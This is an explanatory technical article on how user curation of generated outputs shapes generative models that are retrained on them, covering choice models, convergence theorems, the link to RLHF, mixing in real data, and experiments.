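# How User Selection of Outputs Shapes Generative Models Retrained on Them

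## What the loop is and how selection is modelled

A self-consuming loop is the repeated retraining of a generative model on data produced wholly or partly by earlier models. Image generators and chatbots enter such loops when their outputs end up on the web or in public datasets where developers collect training data. People usually share only the outputs they like, and this selection, called curation, shapes the data the next model learns from. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models curation mathematically and proves that, if the selection follows a single fixed preference and the model is retrained only on curated outputs, it converges on the outputs people favour most.

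### Retraining as copying

A generative model is a probability distribution over possible outputs, with a way to draw samples from it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes training as searching for a distribution p close to the unknown one that produced the data. A large language model computes p(x) by multiplying the probabilities of each token (a word or piece of a word) given all the tokens before it. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, gets its p by learning to remove noise step by step. The theory of the loop mostly leaves out these differences and tracks only the probability of each output x.

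Maximum likelihood, the standard training method for language models, chooses the p under which the average of log p(x) over the training data is highest. Suppose the training data follow a distribution q. The average for p then falls short of the average for q itself by

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) ),

the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q relative to p. It is never negative, and it equals zero only when p and q coincide. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution, the best choice is therefore p = q, which means that the new model copies its training data. If 30 percent of the training pictures show dogs, 30 percent of the new model's pictures will too. Any drift over many rounds has to come from whatever changes the data between one copy and the next.

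### Collapse without selection

Chance alone changes the data, because a finite sample misrepresents its source a little and the next model copies the errors. In the simplest case, which Shumailov and colleagues analysed in 2023 and *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviews, each round fits a normal distribution to the current points and replaces them with the same number of new points drawn from the fit. The spread shrinks toward zero, but the expected distance from the original distribution grows without bound because the mean drifts. Shumailov's group also retrained a small language model on its own text, and the model's error on real text rose before settling 12.5 to 50 percent above its starting level. Alemohammad and colleagues found that, by a standard measure, the distance between a face generator's output and real photographs doubled by the fifth round and then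 levelled off. Bertrand and colleagues proved that the loop can be stable if every round includes real data, though according to Ferbach and colleagues the proof no longer applies once synthetic data exceed a third of the total.

Whether these results amount to "collapse" depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any rise in error to the disappearance of rare cases. Alemohammad's group interpreted its error curve for the face generator as collapse, while critics interpreted the same curve as evidence against collapse because the error stopped rising. From here on, "collapse" means that a model loses diversity until it produces only a small part of what it once could.

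By 2026 there is fair agreement on the extremes. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) summarises earlier theory as showing that models that learn only from their predecessor's outputs degrade severely, and that mixing in real data limits the damage for a broad class of methods. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) had already reported that collapse no longer occurs when synthetic data accumulate beside the real data instead of replacing them. Xie and Hu hold that even a small proportion of synthetic data can start collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theorem in which 0.1 percent is enough to stop more data from improving the model, but a model can stop improving without losing its variety. Schaeffer and colleagues seem closest to right when they call the deletion of all old data unrealistic and the loss of rare cases a real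 threat.

In nearly all of this work, the outputs used for retraining are unfiltered random samples. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* lists human filtering as a topic for future study.

### How selected outputs reach a training set

Midjourney, a commercial image service, answers each prompt with four pictures, and users can then enlarge ("upscale") the ones they prefer, as *Iteratively Prompting Multimodal LLMs to Reproduce Natural and AI-Generated Images* (2024) describes. Much of this happens in a public channel on the chat platform Discord. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *JourneyDB*, downloaded pictures and prompts from that channel and published 4,692,751 images. Ferbach and colleagues use this dataset as their model case, in which the user enlarges one of the four pictures and only that one enters the dataset. This is slightly idealised, because the images share 1,730,639 distinct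 prompts, about 2.7 images for each, so users must often have enlarged several pictures or run the same prompt again.

Ferbach and colleagues point to a second route, through the LAION-Aesthetics datasets. These contain generated images selected by a scoring model that was trained on human ratings from a collection called Simulacra Aesthetic Captions. The collection's documentation warns that the raters came mostly from Western, educated, rich countries. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, add the example of the video service Pika Labs, which also offers users several versions to choose from.

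Sun and colleagues built JourneyDB to test how well AI systems understand generated images, but others have since trained generators on it. In *E-MMDiT*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small image model at the chip maker AMD on 25 million image–text pairs: 11.1 million real images, 9.5 million from the generator FLUX.1 and 4.4 million from JourneyDB. A later training stage used only the synthetic images, nearly a third of which came from JourneyDB. The choices of Midjourney's users therefore helped shape another company's model. This was a single step from one model to a different one, whereas a loop would require the resulting model's outputs to be used for training in turn.

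Other developers reuse less. *MANZANO* (2025) used JourneyDB's prompts to generate 4 million new pairs with a FLUX.1 model, which keeps the users' subjects but discards their choice of picture. In *LLaDA-Image* (2026), 98 percent of the 220 million samples for training image generation are real images. For text there is only an indirect figure. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 percent of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. It is unknown how much of that text someone preferred to an alternative, or how much of it ends up in a training set. None of these figures gives an overall share of selected synthetic data. The reason to study the loop is that the mechanism is real and the amount of AI-generated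 content is growing.

### The choice rule

The reward r(x) is a number for how strongly the selector favours output x. It describes choices, and an output with a high reward need not be accurate or good. Suppose the model draws K candidates x₁, …, x_K. The Luce choice rule, which takes its name from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, gives candidate xₖ the winning probability

exp(r(xₖ)) / [ exp(r(x₁)) + … + exp(r(x_K)) ].

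K is the number of candidates in the pool, which is four for Midjourney. When K = 2, the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model, a standard tool for paired comparisons since 1952. If two candidates have rewards 1 and 0, the user picks the first with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. If the pool instead has one candidate with reward 1 and three with reward 0, the user picks the first with probability e/(e + 3), or about 0.48, nearly twice the 0.25 expected from a random pick.

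Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the selection probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between rewards matter. The odds of choosing one candidate over another also don't depend on what else is in the pool. This makes the mathematics tractable but the rule less realistic, because it cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) reports this weakness from earlier critics of the Bradley–Terry model. Some papers loosen the rule. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds a random term to each reward to represent differences between raters and inconsistency within one rater. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward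 by a sharpness parameter τ. When τ is near zero, users pick almost at random, and when it is very large, they nearly always pick the candidate with the highest reward.

Choice and copying together make one round of the loop. Let a model produce only two outputs, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, each half the time, and let users choose from pairs. A quarter of the pairs are A and A. Half are mixed, and A wins 73 percent of those. The selected data then contain A with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.731, about 0.616, and the retrained model copies that figure. The round has multiplied the probability of A by 1.23 and that of B by 0.77. This multiplier is the curation weight H(x). In general it is the average of

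K · exp(r(x)) / [ exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y₁)) + … + exp(r(y_{K−1})) ]

over K − 1 rivals y drawn from the current model. The fraction without the leading K is always below 1, so H(x) stays below K. A single round of choosing among four pictures cannot make any picture more than four times as likely.

The papers use two measures of how far a model has moved. Total variation distance is half the sum of |p(x) − q(x)| over all outputs. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same event. In the example, it is 0.116, and the KL divergence of the new model relative to the old is 0.027. KL has no upper limit, and KL(q‖p) becomes infinite as soon as p gives zero probability to an output q can produce, even a rare one whose loss barely changes total variation.

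### Reference data and the papers' notations

Training sets usually contain more than the latest selected outputs. Reference data come from a fixed source, either real data or the first model's outputs, and enter in every round. If they make up a share α of the training data, exact copying gives

pₜ₊₁(x) = α · p_ref(x) + (1 − α) · pₜ(x) · H(x).

With α = 0.5 and reference data split evenly between A and B, the example's first round raises A to 0.558 instead of 0.616. A large enough α can keep the loop stable permanently. Notation for this share varies across papers. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) splits the data three ways, into real data, unselected synthetic data and human-curated data.

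| Work | Its notation | Reference share α |
|---|---|---|
| Ferbach and colleagues; Wei and Zhang | λ, curated data per unit of reference data | 1/(1 + λ) |
| Zhao and colleagues | α | α |
| Wei and colleagues | η, curated share | 1 − η |
| Zhang and colleagues | λ_R, real share | λ_R |
| Falahati and colleagues | none; the original data shrink to a vanishing part of a growing dataset | 0 in the limit |

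When λ = 1/2, two thirds of the training data is reference data. When λ = 1, half is, and when λ is infinite, none is. Bertrand's limit of one third synthetic data corresponds to λ = 1/2.

### The link to reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers also steer models toward preferences on purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) they first fit a reward function to people's comparisons of outputs, and then adjust the model to score well on it without straying far from where it began. In symbols, they look for the distribution π that maximises

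E_π[r(x)] − β · KL(π‖π_start),

where β > 0 sets the price of leaving the starting model. The solution is

π*(x) = π_start(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

with Z the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, write r(x) as β · log exp(r(x)/β). The objective then becomes β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*), and since KL is never negative, nothing beats π = π*. For the model that starts with A and B at one half each, β = 1 moves A to 0.73, β = 0.5 to 0.88, and β = 0.1 to above 0.9999. A cheap departure from the starting point ends in near-certainty.

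The curated loop has no such objective. Nobody computes r, and each new model is trained only on the selected candidates. Even so, Ferbach and colleagues showed that for very large pools each round multiplies probabilities by the same kind of exponential factor, which is why they describe curation as implicit preference optimisation. In practice, a developer who runs RLHF chooses β, while in the loop the selection pressure builds up with every round of retraining.

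### What the models of the loop leave open

The most obvious modelling choice is who selects. The selectors may be a public with uniform preferences or a crowd of raters who disagree. Falahati and colleagues have the developer select before the public does, and Wei and Zhang let a fraction φ of the selectors act in bad faith. A learned scorer can also replace the users. Most of these analyses hold preferences fixed, but Wei and colleagues let users' preferences drift toward what the model has shown them. The training data may also include reference data, unselected outputs, or outputs from another model with its own users.

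Refitting matters as much as selection but gets less attention. Many of the convergence results assume the exact copying described above. Falahati and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption ignores optimisation error, noise and forgetting in practical training. Zhang and colleagues instead have each model minimise a loss over its parameters, which is closer to practice, but their proofs require a loss with a single well-behaved minimum, which deep neural networks do not generally have.

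## One fixed preference and no other data

In the simplest version of the loop, each new model trains only on outputs that users selected from its predecessor, and all users share one fixed reward function. Bertrand, Ferbach and colleagues note in *Some Challenges around Retraining Generative Models on Their Own Data* that without selection, the loop does not improve the model, even when it avoids collapse. Selection pushes the model in a consistent direction, and Ferbach and colleagues worked out where this leads when training uses only selected outputs, meaning the reference share α is 0.

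### From selection to an update rule

Let pₜ(x) be the probability that the model of round t produces output x. The model draws K candidates independently, and users pick one by the Luce choice rule. Output x can win from any of the K places in the pool. It occupies the first place with probability pₜ(x), and its chance of winning from there is the Luce probability averaged over the K − 1 rivals y. All places are alike and only one candidate wins, so the total chance is K times the chance from the first place. K times the averaged Luce probability is the curation weight H(x), so if the next model copies the winners exactly, then

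pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · H(x).

The weight stays below K and depends on x only through its reward, and a higher reward always means a higher weight.

For large pools the formula simplifies. Dividing top and bottom by K turns H(x) into the average of

exp(r(x)) / [ exp(r(x))/K + (exp(r(y₁)) + … + exp(r(y_{K−1})))/K ].

The candidate's own term in the denominator, exp(r(x))/K, shrinks to nothing. By the law of large numbers, the rivals' terms settle at the average of exp(r) under the current model, written Mₜ. The update becomes

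pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)) / Mₜ,

which is the exponential tilt. It requires only that Mₜ is finite.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses the same selection rule for choosing among a chatbot's answers while it is in use, with no retraining. It shows that the KL divergence between the distribution selected from a finite pool and the tilt is at most log(1 + CV²/K), where CV is the standard deviation of exp(r) divided by its mean, so the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/K. Sharp selection, according to the paper, needs a pool larger than one divided by the probability of the best output, because users can only pick outputs that are in the pool. Small pools therefore slow the spread of rare outputs in particular. If the first model produces an output once in 10,000 draws and K = 4, that output's share can at most quadruple per round, so it needs at least seven rounds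 to reach a majority, however much people like it.

### An example with three outputs

Suppose the first model produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The values of exp(r) are then 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and their probability-weighted average is 2.79. When K is large, the first round multiplies the probability of A by 0.36, B by 0.97 and C by 2.65.

| Round | A, large K | B, large K | C, large K | C, K = 2 |
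|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

B's share falls from the start, although its reward of 1 is above the average reward of 0.7. An output's share grows only when its exp(r) is above the average exp(r), and C raises that average above B's value. With pairs, B's share rises for two rounds, reaching 0.35, before C displaces it.

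Selecting from pairs slows the process but does not change its direction. When K = 2, C takes seven rounds to reach 0.93, compared with three for very large pools. Midjourney's pool of four falls in between, with C reaching 0.40 in the first round. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the KL gap between the tilt and the true update at 0.17 for K = 4, and the actual gap is 0.04.

### Why t rounds equal RLHF with β = 1/t

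At large K every round multiplies by the same factor exp(r(x)) and then rescales. After t rounds the factors have combined into

pₜ(x) = p₀(x) · exp(t · r(x)) / Z,

with Z again the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The solution of the RLHF problem has the same form, with exp(r(x)/β) in place of exp(t · r(x)). The two coincide when β = 1/t. Three rounds of the loop in the example give the distribution that a developer would get from RLHF with β = 1/3, and ten rounds correspond to β = 0.1.

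The procedures that produce these identical distributions differ. RLHF penalizes the model for moving away from a fixed starting point. Each round of the loop amounts to RLHF with β = 1 relative to the previous model, so the reference point moves with the model and the total departure has no limit. Bertrand and colleagues point out that the data differ too, because a dataset such as JourneyDB holds only the winning images, while RLHF normally uses comparisons that include the losers. Ferbach and colleagues cite experiments by Kirk and colleagues in which a single pass of RLHF made a language model's output less varied, which fits the shared formula.

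For small pools the equivalence is only approximate. One round with K = 2 multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(0.47) and those of C against A by exp(0.76). RLHF would multiply them by exp(1/β) and exp(2/β), so the second exponent would be exactly twice the first. No value of β fits both, because choosing from pairs compresses differences at the top of the scale. The claim that users' choices "are" RLHF therefore holds only for pools much larger than the four pictures that Midjourney offers.

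### Why the reward rises in every round

Ferbach and colleagues prove that selection raises the average of exp(r) in every round, by an amount that depends on how much the outputs still differ. Let r* be the smallest number that no output's reward exceeds. Then

Eₜ₊₁[exp(r)] ≥ Eₜ[exp(r)] + ((K − 1)/K) · Varₜ[exp(r)] / exp(r*),

where E is the average and Var the variance under the model of the round shown.

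The proof looks at a single pool. Write wᵢ for exp(r(xᵢ)). The Luce rule picks candidate i with probability wᵢ/Σw, so the winner's w is Σw²/Σw on average. This exceeds the plain average of the pool by

Σ (wᵢ − wⱼ)² / (K · Σw),

with the upper sum running over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Each squared difference is twice the variance on average, and Σw is at most K · exp(r*). Putting these together gives the inequality. In the three-output example it guarantees a rise of at least 0.39 in the first round when K = 2, and the actual rise is 0.74.

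The average can never exceed exp(r*), so the total of the guaranteed gains is limited. The variances of all rounds therefore add up to less than exp(2r*) · K/(K − 1), and the variance must fall to zero. This alone would still allow the loop to settle at a lower reward, so Ferbach and colleagues also show that the total probability of outputs near the top never falls. If k of the K candidates in a pool are near the top, one of them is selected with probability at least k/K. As long as the average is clearly below exp(r*), these outputs keep the variance above some positive level and the average keeps rising, so it converges to exp(r*).

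This result is closely related to one in biology, stated by the statistician R. A. Fisher in 1930, that fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version for separate generations. If each type reproduces in proportion to its fitness f and offspring never mutate, the mean of f rises in each generation by exactly Var(f) divided by the mean of f. With f = exp(r), this is the loop at large K, and *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* (2021) does the same calculation for exponential weights. In the example, exp(r) has variance 5.83 and mean 2.79, so the first round raises the mean by 2.09. The inequality of Ferbach and colleagues divides the variance by the ceiling exp(r*) instead of the mean. This gives a weaker bound, an increase of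 at least 0.79 in the example, but the inequality has a counterpart for every pool size.

The biological theorem also has a well-known restriction. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) shows that when fitness depends on the make-up of the population, the change in mean fitness has a second term besides the variance. That term vanishes only in special cases, such as constant fitness. In the loop, constant fitness means that users' preferences don't change in response to the model's outputs. If they do, variety among the outputs still produces change, but not necessarily improvement.

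### Where the loop ends

The main theorem of Ferbach and colleagues gives the limit of pₜ. Call the outputs with reward r* the top set, and suppose the first model produces them with positive probability. Let p* be the first model restricted to the top set and rescaled, so p*(x) = p₀(x)/P₀(top) on the top set and zero elsewhere. Then KL(p*‖pₜ) goes to zero as t grows.

The key step is that H(x) depends only on the reward. All outputs in the top set have the same reward, so every round multiplies them by the same factor and leaves their proportions to one another unchanged. On the top set, pₜ(x) is therefore p*(x) times Pₜ(top), the probability that the current model gives to the whole set. Inserting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

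KL(p*‖pₜ) = −log Pₜ(top).

In the example, the top set is C alone, and the divergence falls from 1.61 to 0.64, 0.22 and 0.08 over three rounds at large K. The remaining step is to show that Pₜ(top) goes to 1. With finitely many outputs, this follows because the rising average of exp(r) can approach exp(r*) only if the probability of outputs below the top goes to 0. In a continuous space, probability might instead concentrate just below the top. Ferbach and colleagues rule this out by showing that whenever the group of top and near-top outputs gains probability, the top set gains at least P₀(top) times as much.

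Zhao and colleagues' model adds noise to the rewards, but they reach the same limit when they remove the noise. They also show that the probabilities converge uniformly over the top set.

The limit keeps whatever variety the first model had among its highest-reward outputs, so the collapse is more severe when fewer outputs tie for the highest reward. If half of all pictures tie, the loop discards only the other half, but if a single picture has the highest reward, the loop keeps only that one.

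Ferbach and colleagues also describe every fixed point, meaning every distribution that another round leaves unchanged. A distribution is a fixed point exactly when all its outputs have the same reward, even if that reward is low. In the example, a model that produces only A never changes, because users can only pick A. Where the loop ends therefore depends on what the first model could produce. This means the loop is not a contraction, which would bring every starting model to the same distribution.

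The theorem does not give the rate at which lower-reward outputs disappear, but it can be calculated from the update rule. Once the top set dominates, each round with a large pool size K multiplies the share of an output whose reward is δ below the top by about exp(−δ). For pairs, the factor is about 2/(1 + exp(δ)). With a gap of 1, an output keeps 37 percent of its share after each round with large pools and 54 percent with pairs. With a gap of 0.01, the share takes about 70 rounds to halve even with large pools. Strongly disliked outputs therefore disappear within a few model generations, while outputs nearly tied with the best could remain through any realistic number of generations.

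The mathematics also leaves out the prompt. Midjourney's users compare four pictures made from the same prompt, so the argument applies to each prompt separately. If the model copies exactly, it will still draw both dogs and bathrooms on request, but it will draw the favourite kind of each.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The mildest assumption is that the reward is bounded. Any continuous reward on images has a maximum, because pixel values lie in a fixed range. Without a bound, the loop can behave differently. Suppose the outputs are numbers, the first model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and r(x) = x. Each round of exponential tilting then raises the mean by 1 and leaves the standard deviation at 1. The average reward grows forever, there is no limit distribution, and the model loses no diversity.

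Positive starting probability on the top set is a stronger requirement, and it fails whenever the best output is a single point in a continuous space. With the same starting model and the reward −(x − 2)²/2, which is highest at x = 2, the model after t rounds at large K is a normal distribution with mean 2t/(t + 1) and standard deviation 1/√(t + 1). These are 1.5 and 0.5 after three rounds, and 1.98 and 0.1 after 99. The exact point 2 has probability zero in every round, so the formula for p* would divide by zero. In every round, the KL divergence between the model and a point mass at 2 is infinite, and the total variation distance is 1. Only the statement about the average reward and the fact that samples fall ever closer to 2 still hold.

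In practice this is still collapse, and it's a more extreme case than the theorem covers. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, reached the same limit by a different method. They repeatedly trained an image generator on its own samples, weighting each sample by w(x), which increased with a computed reward. If the model learns perfectly, its density after N rounds is proportional to p₀(x) · w(x)^N, which converges to a point mass if there is a single best point. Their experiments also showed a loss of diversity, and they added a penalty on the distance from the original model to prevent it.

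The loop also cannot produce anything that the first model never produces. Each round multiplies an output's probability by a weight, so a probability of zero stays zero. The reward r* is the highest reward among the first model's outputs, which may be far below that of the best possible output. If the example had a fourth output D with reward 5, and the first model never produced it, the loop would still end at C. If the first model produced D once in a million draws, then for large K, D would overtake C in the fifth round and make up 94 percent of the outputs. Harris describes the same restriction for evolution without mutation, where the population ends with the fittest types among those present at the start.

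This rise from one in a million to near-certainty depends on unlimited samples. A developer who draws 50,000 candidates in the first round has about a 5 percent chance of seeing D. If D does not appear, a model that exactly copies the selected data gives it probability zero, and it cannot reappear in later rounds. The theorem is therefore least reliable for rare outputs.

Finite samples also disturb the balance within the top set, since random draws do not preserve proportions exactly. The effect is small for common outputs. If each round copies the frequencies of 2,500 selected outputs, random drift between two equally good outputs takes about 1,700 rounds to halve the expected chance that two draws differ. Selection acts far faster than that. Drift is faster when fewer outputs are selected each round.

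Exact refitting is the hardest assumption to defend. Ferbach and colleagues say that their results on selected data assume a perfect learner and do not refer to any particular training algorithm. A real network reproduces its training data imprecisely. It may create outputs that the previous model did not produce, so the loop would no longer be limited by the first model. It may also keep spoiling the best outputs. Imperfect copying resembles mutation in evolution. Harris reviews a model in which a tall, narrow fitness peak loses to a lower but broader one, because most mutated descendants of the narrow peak fall off it. By analogy, a loop with an imprecise learner could settle on outputs that are good and easy to reproduce, and pass over better ones that the network rarely gets right. Nobody seems to have tested this for selected outputs.

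In the theory, unpopular outputs lose probability automatically because all probabilities must sum to one. *SIFR* (2026), which studies image generators of the same family that Fan and colleagues used, reports that repeated fine-tuning with positive weights fails in practice for two reasons. The model collapses toward the outputs with the highest reward, and it gets an explicit signal to fit good samples but none to move away from bad ones. Selected data also contain only positive examples, so real models may lose unpopular outputs more slowly than the formula predicts.

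The assumption of a single preference probably matters most for whether collapse happens at all, while imperfect copying and finite samples mostly affect how fast and how cleanly it happens. Ferbach and colleagues sketch an extension to several rewards but prove nothing about its limit, since the best outputs under one reward may not be the best under another. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) prove that under certain conditions a mixture of rewards leads to a stable and diverse model.

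### The experiments

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on artificial data and small photographs, without human participants. A formula or a trained classifier supplied the reward, and the computer drew the winners by the Luce rule. The experiments therefore test whether real networks follow the mathematics, but not whether real users choose as the rule assumes.

The first dataset consists of points in the plane, grouped into eight normally distributed clusters. The team trained a small diffusion model on 5,000 points. In every round it generated 10,000 points, compared them in pairs, kept the 5,000 winners and trained a new model on them from scratch. The reward was highest within distance 1 of one cluster's centre and fell steeply outside. After eight rounds the model produced only that cluster. The theory predicts a similar speed. If one cluster starts with an eighth of the probability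 and its points win every comparison with points from other clusters, its share rises from 0.13 to 0.23, 0.41, 0.66, 0.88 and 0.99 in five rounds.

The flat region around the centre is there to give the top set positive starting probability. Without it, the points would have contracted toward a single spot. In a variant with four equally good regions, the model kept the four clusters in those regions and dropped the other four. The variance of the reward fell to zero, while the points remained widely spread. This run is the more informative of the two because it confirms that the loop removes differences in reward but not other differences.

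The second dataset, two moons, consists of two interlocking crescents. The reward was the probability that a classifier assigned to one of them. After five rounds of retraining, only that crescent remained.

For photographs, the team used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, of which 2,500 were kept. The reward was five times the probability that an image showed an airplane, as estimated by a classifier with 92.39 percent accuracy. Selection therefore favored an image with an airplane probability of 1 over an image with a probability of 0 by odds of about 148 to 1. Over ten rounds, the model collapsed to producing airplanes. Wei and Zhang later repeated the loop with honest selection and also saw the share of airplanes grow.

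The collapse on CIFAR-10 went in the direction the theory predicts, but it seems to have been slower than it would be with exact copying. If each of the 2,500 winners came from a pool of twenty, the share of airplanes should, by the formula, rise from 10 percent to roughly 80 percent in a single round. In the experiment, it reached its maximum only toward the end of the ten rounds. A likely reason is that the team fine-tuned the previous model each round instead of retraining from scratch, which would have taken 20 hours on one processor each time. Fine-tuning can leave part of the old distribution in place.

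Image quality did not obviously suffer, and someone inspecting single images from the final model would have had little reason to suspect a problem. The usual measure of distance between generated and real images rose steeply, but Ferbach and colleagues attribute most of the rise to the skewed classes. Precision, which measures how many generated images look like real ones, went up, while recall, which measures how much of the variety of real images the model still covers, went down.

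In the last experiment, the reward was fifteen times the classifier's confidence, meaning the highest probability it gave to any class. This selects for clear, recognisable pictures rather than for any particular class. Average confidence rose over twenty rounds, as the theory predicts, but some classes also grew while others shrank. Three independent runs gave very similar curves, so chance does not explain the skew.

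This happens because the classifier recognises some classes more easily than others. Suppose every image of one class scored a confidence of 0.97 and every image of another 0.95, so that their rewards differed by 0.3. At large K, each round would shift the odds between the two classes by a factor of 1.35, and twenty rounds would shift them about 400-fold. A difference that nobody would notice in one round becomes the main feature of the model. Ferbach and colleagues warn that on a filtered internet, people who select only for quality could still unintentionally strengthen biases. The experiment supports that concern when the same scorer judges every round and no other data enter the loop.

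## Adding real data in every round

Most developers do not train on selected outputs alone but add material from outside the loop, such as photographs or human-written text. With a share α of such reference data in every round, the update is

pₜ₊₁(x) = α · p_ref(x) + (1 − α) · pₜ(x) · H(x).

From the first round on, every output keeps at least α times its reference probability, so the model cannot lose it completely. With α = 0.1, however, an output's probability may still fall 90 percent below its reference value. Falahati and colleagues call mixing in real data a partial remedy that does not fully restore diversity.

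### Why the model drifts away from the real data

Without selection, real data keep the model stable. Bertrand and colleagues had proved this only for synthetic shares up to one third, and Ferbach and colleagues extend the proof to larger shares in their Theorem 2.2. They consider a model with adjustable parameters whose best version lies at a distance ε from the data. The constant a measures how sharply the average log-likelihood peaks at that best version, and L measures how much this curvature can vary from output to output. Let λ be the ratio of synthetic to real data. If Lε < a and λ < a/(2Lε), a model that starts close enough to the best version converges to it exponentially fast. A model class that fits the data well therefore needs little real data. With Lε/a = 0.1, any real share above one sixth is enough. With a perfect fit, any positive real share α works, and each round multiplies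 the remaining error in the parameters by about 1 − α.

Selection removes this resting point. Suppose the model has reached the reference distribution exactly. One more round gives

pₜ₊₁(x) = p_ref(x) · [α + (1 − α) · H(x)],

which equals p_ref(x) only where H(x) = 1. This holds for all outputs at once only if they all have the same reward. As soon as users prefer some real-looking outputs to others, even a perfect model of the data moves away from the data in the next round.

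Outputs of earlier models cannot replace the real data either. Ferbach and colleagues show that, without selection, a model trained each round on outputs from all earlier models in fixed proportions stops changing after the first such round and gets no closer to the real data.

### Bounds on the reward and on the distance

Two further theorems of Ferbach and colleagues limit where the mixed loop can go. Both assume that the first model equals the reference distribution. By Theorem 2.3, in every round t ≥ 1,

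Eₜ[exp(r)] ≥ E_ref[exp(r)] + α²(1 − α) · ((K − 1)/K) · Var_ref[exp(r)] / exp(r*).

The proof uses the gain from one round of selection, which is proportional to the variance of exp(r). Since a share α of the model's distribution is always reference data, some of the reference variance always remains, so selection can still produce a gain.

The inequality guarantees that the reward stays above its starting level, but it estimates the size of the increase poorly. The factor α²(1 − α) is largest at α = 2/3 and goes to zero as the reference share shrinks, even though selection has the most influence when that share is small. Suppose 10 percent of the reference data is a liked output with reward 1 and the rest is an output with reward 0. With α = 0.5 and very large pools, the theorem guarantees that the average of exp(r) rises by 0.012, but in the long run it rises by 0.42. Zhao and colleagues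 prove a stronger bound for large pools, which guarantees a long-run rise of 0.049. When they compare their results with earlier work, they overlook Theorem 2.3 and credit Ferbach and colleagues with no result on improvement under mixing.

Theorem 2.4 limits the distance from the reference. If λ < 1/(K − 1), then

KL(pₜ‖p_ref) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1))

in every round. The proof follows the ratio pₜ(x)/p_ref(x). Selection multiplies a probability by less than K, so if the ratio is at most m in one round, it is at most α + (1 − α)Km in the next. When (1 − α)K is below 1, the ratio can never exceed 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)). For pairs and λ = 1/2, no output ever becomes more than twice as common as in the reference data, and the KL divergence stays below 0.69. In the two-output example it only reaches about 0.003, because a reward gap of 1 is far milder than the worst case in the proof.

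Together, the theorems show that retraining keeps the model's reward above the reference's and its distance from the reference limited. They do not show whether the model settles at one point within these limits or keeps moving.

### Convergence when users choose from a small pool

Zhao and colleagues prove that the retraining process settles if the share α of reference data is large enough. Suppose two models differ by a total variation distance d. We can draw one sample from each so that the two samples coincide with probability 1 − d. Two pools of K samples drawn this way are identical with probability at least 1 − Kd, and when the pools are identical, users who make the same random choice in both select the same output. The selected distributions therefore differ by at most Kd, and mixing the same reference data into both reduces this bound to (1 − α)Kd.

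The update is a contraction if ρ = (1 − α)K is below 1, which means

α > (K − 1)/K.

There is then a single fixed point, every starting model converges to it, and the distance to it shrinks at least by the factor ρ in each round. The condition is that of Theorem 2.4, rewritten in terms of α. It does not restrict the rewards, which may even be unbounded. But the share of reference data must exceed 50 percent when users choose between two outputs, 75 percent when they choose among four, as on Midjourney, and 95 percent when they choose among twenty.

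Zhao and colleagues leave convergence below the threshold as an open problem and also ask whether the threshold is sharp. A case with two outputs, A and B, shows that it is sharp in one respect. Suppose the reference data contain only B, and A's reward is 3 units higher. With K = 4 and α = 0.5, a first model that produces only B stays there forever. If the first model produces A at all, however rarely, A's share grows by up to 74 percent per round until it settles at about 41 percent. The process therefore has two fixed points, and which one it reaches depends on the starting model. For any α below (K − 1)/K, a large enough reward gap creates more than one fixed point in this way, so no theorem can guarantee a single fixed point for all rewards and all reference data at such an α.

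The loop may still converge there. With only two outputs, it converges for every α above zero and every pool size. The selected share of the better output rises with its current share, but more slowly as that share grows, which rules out oscillation. If the reference data contain both outputs, the loop converges to the same limit from every starting point. The theorem's threshold is probably much stricter than necessary in ordinary cases, where the first model learned from the reference data and contains much the same outputs.

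### An explicit limit for very large pools

For finite pools there is no general formula for the limit. For very large ones Zhao and colleagues find it by solving the update for a distribution that no longer changes:

p∞(x) = p_ref(x) · α / [ 1 − (1 − α) · exp(r(x)) / M ].

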